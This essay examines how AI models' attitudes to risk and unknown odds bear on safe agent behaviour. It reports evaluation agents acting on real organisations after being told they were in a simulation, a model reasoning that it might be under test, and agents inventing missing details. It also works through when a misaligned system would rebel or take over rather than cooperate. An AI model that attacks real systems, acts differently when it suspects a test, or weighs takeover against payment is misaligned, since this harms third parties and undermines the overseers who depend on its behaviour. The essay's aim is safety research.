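Even when the odds are known, a model's apparent attitude to risk can depend on whether it is asked to choose between gambles or to price them. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an experiment with 25,920 calls to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and DeepSeek V4-Pro. In its opening example, a business has one sales lead with an 80 per cent chance of a $300 job and another with a 20 per cent chance of a $1,400 job. The model recommends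 calling the safer lead first, but when asked what to sell each lead for, it puts a higher price on the riskier one. An expected-utility maximiser would ordinarily put the higher price on the lead it preferred. An experimenter who asked models to choose between urns could therefore reach a different conclusion from one who asked them to price the bets.

Replacing numerical odds with words also makes it hard to separate a model's estimate of the odds from its dislike of vagueness. One prompt in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) has the model choose between a stated percentage chance of winning $100 and a chance described only in words. By varying the percentage, an experimenter can find the number that the model treats as equal to the phrase. Suppose this number is 60 per cent for "likely". The model could be estimating the odds at 60 per cent, or it could be estimating them higher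 and avoiding the vague bet. To find out, the experimenter would also need the number for a bet that the event will not happen. If that number were 40 per cent, the model would be neutral about the vagueness. If it were 25 per cent, the two numbers would add up to 15 points less than 100. Wu and colleagues used this shortfall to measure ambiguity aversion in students.

Assigned roles and emotions also affect the results. When Bini and colleagues told models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility, the share of rational answers to the preference questions rose by about 4 percentage points. Tak and colleagues found that telling Qwen3-4B to act sad made it choose the known urn slightly more often, while adding a pattern associated with sadness to its internal activations made it do so less often, especially when the prize was large. An attitude that changes this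 easily is a poor basis for predicting what an agent will do in real use.

### Stated beliefs and actual choices

A model's reasoning may also raise the possibility that a question is a test. Tak and colleagues print Qwen3-8B's reasoning about a choice between receiving $20 and receiving $30. The model wrote that an AI cannot receive money, raised several times the possibility that the user was testing it, and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", but then chose the $30. One example does not show how common this is, but it shows that the conclusion a model writes down may not determine what it does.

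*When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* describes a more systematic gap between belief and choice. In an experiment on eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, cues unrelated to the payoffs changed the models' investment recommendations, but their probability estimates stayed close to those that Bayes' rule requires.

An evaluator who wants to explain an agent's caution has to record both the probability it states and the action it takes. Suppose a change of wording raises the agent's stated probability that the task is real from 0.05 to 0.2, and the agent asks a person before deleting records instead of going ahead. The change in belief is enough to explain the change in action. If the agent starts asking while still stating a probability of 0.05, something else must have caused the change, possibly aversion to unknown odds or an irrelevant cue.

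### When a model has reason to think the target is simulated

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that faults in the test set-up had led its models to act on real organisations during evaluations. In the four cases described earlier, the models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation, which gave them a strong reason to believe, wrongly, that their targets were not real.

Aversion to unknown odds would not have stopped an agent that trusted those instructions. Suppose proceeding is worth +1 in a test and −9 in real use, as in the proceed-or-ask problem, and the agent puts the chance of real use at 0.001. The expected value of proceeding is then 0.99. Even a risk-averse agent would go ahead unless it weighted losses more than 111 times as heavily as gains. A maxmin agent that considered chances from 0.0001 to 0.01 would value proceeding at 0.9, its expected value at the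 highest of those chances, and would also go ahead.

The agent's response to later evidence matters more. Suppose it notices something that is 50 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, such as a website that nobody would have bothered to fake. By Bayes' rule, this evidence multiplies the odds that the task is real by 50, and a second, independent sign of the same strength multiplies them by 50 again. The table shows the value of proceeding, with asking worth 0.

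| Initial chance of real use | Before any sign | After one sign | After two signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bayesian, 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.52 | −6.1 |
| Maxmin, 0.0001 to 0.01 | 0.90 | −2.4 | −8.6 |

The maxmin agent asks after one sign that the target is real and the Bayesian asks after two, but a Bayesian that started with a probability of 0.01 that the target is real would also ask after one. An agent that is certain the target is simulated never asks, whatever its attitude to risk or ambiguity, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero.

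A confident false belief is therefore a simpler explanation for Anthropic's cases than any attitude to unknown odds. But the instructions do not prove that the models held that belief. A model might have suspected that the target was real and carried on because it gave too little weight to the harm. An evaluator could check by repeating the scenario in a properly isolated environment and telling the model that the target is real. If the model then stopped, that would suggest the false belief was responsible. If it carried on, correcting the belief would not be enough to make it safe.

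### Training for risk aversion

For the risk-averse systems that it wants companies to train, Forethought recommends, as an ideal, the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the system's wealth, including the present value of its future payments, and α sets its risk aversion. This is the exponential type of utility, so the system does not become bolder as it grows richer.

With α = 0.01 and wealth in dollars, a payment of $394 has a utility of about 0.98, and no amount of wealth has a utility above 1. A misaligned system would therefore prefer a 51 per cent chance of $394 to a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe. At α = 0.000001, its developers would have to offer about $3.94 million for the same result. Forethought also warns against making α too large. At α = 0.1, the system would rather steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success than cooperate for a 51 per cent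 chance of $394.

Uncertainty about tests helps to deter AI systems from rebelling. Forethought points out that a misaligned system may suspect that an apparent opportunity to take over is a test. Suppose it thinks the opportunity is equally likely to be real or a test, and it would have a 90 per cent chance of success if the opportunity were real. Its overall chance of success is then 45 per cent, so it would accept a 50 per cent chance of a large enough payment rather than try to take over.

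Ambiguity aversion could reverse this choice, since it makes a system safer only if the safe option has the better-known odds. A maxmin system with the same utility function might think the chance of a real opportunity is anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, and the chance that its developers will keep their promise is anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. It would then value rebellion at about 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and cooperation at no more than 0.2, so it would rebel.

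Whether Forethought's training would also produce aversion to unknown odds depends on how much each running copy of a system cares about payments to the others. Forethought considers both extremes. If a copy cares only about its own payments, its decisions don't form a bundle with other copies' decisions. If it cares equally about all payments, the copies in effect share one exponential utility function, and a large bundle can bring them close to worst-case reasoning. If two such copies each have a 51 per cent chance of receiving $394, their expected utility is about 0.75 when the company decides separately whether to pay each copy, but only 0.51 when one decision settles both payments. Forethought recommends paying every copy, which is meant to secure cooperation in either case.

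The proposal would do little to prevent the kind of accident that Anthropic disclosed. Being risk-averse about its own resources gives an agent no reason to hesitate before damaging someone else's system, unless the damage affects its own payments.

Forethought supports the proposal with arguments and calculations, and only outlines possible training methods. It is cautiously optimistic because a wide range of risk aversion would be enough and trainers could reward it accurately. For example, they can check whether a system chooses $40 for sure over an even chance of $100 or nothing. Forethought suggests that companies first measure how risk averse their current systems are. The finding that models choose safer gambles but put higher prices on riskier ones is a reason to measure risk aversion in several ways, and to check that training on one kind of question carries over to others.

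### Training for ambiguity aversion

An earlier project at DeepMind trained agents to be cautious about risk and about ambiguity. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) built on work in meta-training, where an agent with memory practises on many tasks and learns how to adapt to new ones. Earlier researchers had shown that meta-training can produce a Bayesian agent that is neutral towards both risk and ambiguity. Grau-Moya and colleagues changed these attitudes by changing the agents' training experience.

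To change an agent's attitude to risk, they made the environment respond as though it anticipated the agent's plans. An agent becomes risk seeking if its training environment keeps helping its plans succeed. To change its attitude to ambiguity, they used an ensemble, a group of models that tend to agree about familiar situations and disagree about new ones. The agent learns from experience what to do when the models disagree.

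The paper's formula for ambiguity aversion is the maxmin rule, with the ensemble serving as the set of distributions. As the ensemble's members learn from the same evidence, their predictions converge and the agent behaves more like an ordinary Bayesian. Grau-Moya and colleagues also describe an agent that falls back on a default, such as stopping, when ambiguity is too high.

They report that their agents became sensitive to risk and ambiguity in basic decision experiments, so they went further than Forethought, which has only proposed a method. But these results do not show that the same training would work for a language model that uses tools.

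Trainers would also find it harder to reward ambiguity aversion accurately. Grau-Moya and colleagues give the example of a box of marbles with unknown payoffs. An agent that assigns probabilities to the possible payoffs may choose a box with known payoffs just because it is risk-averse. They also suggest swapping the payoffs of the two colours, as Ellsberg's pair of bets does, to detect an agent that merely expects few winning marbles. A trainer who rewarded the known option without this swap might teach the agent to be pessimistic about one colour rather than averse to ambiguity. The trainer also has to decide which probabilities belong in the set before there is a correct answer to reward.

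An ensemble also gives no warning when all its members make the same mistake. If every member accepted a false statement that a target was simulated, they would all agree, and the agent would have no sign of uncertainty.

### Stopping when information is missing

A more recent proposal resembles the default of stopping but doesn't require the agent to be ambiguity averse. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, call for "informed abstention", in which an agent pauses before its next action, identifies what is missing and takes a specific step to resolve the problem. They describe three reasons to pause:

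- **Missing details.** A user asks the agent to give Sarah a bonus without saying which Sarah, how much or why. The agent asks for those details.
- **An unconfirmed fact.** The agent cannot confirm something on which its next step depends. It makes one limited check and hands the task to a person if that fails.
- **Missing approval.** The next step would make a commitment or a major change that the user has not clearly approved. The agent explains the consequences and asks for approval.

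An agent that cannot tell whether records are real or dummies has a fact to check. A maxmin agent may prefer not to check it, but a rule could require it to.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that current benchmarks encourage agents to proceed, because many reward finishing a task and give no credit for a justified pause. Some tests of web agents give zero both to an agent that stops and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. If the proceed-or-ask problem were scored this way, an agent would get 1 for finishing a test and 0 for asking or causing harm. Proceeding would have an expected score of 1 − p, where p is the probability that the task is real, so the agent should proceed unless it is certain that the task is real. Training on such scores could make an agent reckless without changing its attitude to risk or to unknown odds.

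A 2024 study by Ruan and colleagues has been cited as evidence that AI agents often mishandle incomplete instructions. It tested agents in 144 simulated cases where users meant no harm but left out details. Even the safest agent failed 23.9 per cent of the time, and agents often invented missing information instead of asking for it.

In their own preliminary evaluation, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian used software to enforce pauses in 144 scenarios with seven model families. It blocked 87.5 to 91 per cent of hazardous actions, and usability on authorised scenarios was 75 to 92 per cent. The software can be made stricter or more permissive, depending on how much inconvenience its users will accept.

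The same trade-off appears in the proceed-or-ask problem. Suppose a guard blocks 90 per cent of actions that would cause harm and lets through 80 per cent of safe ones, and a blocked action is worth 0. Trying to proceed with the guard in place is then worth

0.8 × (1 − p) − 0.1 × 9p = 0.8 − 1.7p.

| Chance of real use, p | Proceed without a guard | Proceed with the guard | Always ask |
|---|---|---|---|
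| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −2 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −4 | −0.05 | 0 |

A risk-neutral Bayesian developer would use the guard if p were between about 0.024 and 0.47. A maxmin developer who considered every p from 0.01 to 0.3 would use it too, because the guard's worst-case value, 0.29, is better than either alternative's. So the two developers could both choose the guard even if they disagreed about how to treat unknown odds.

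A guard can also stop an agent that is certain its target is simulated, because the guard does not depend on the agent's confidence. In Anthropic's cases, a rule could have barred the model from attacking any system until a check showed that the environment was isolated. The rule would have worked only if its designers had foreseen the need for that check and based the check on evidence other than the instructions, which were wrong.
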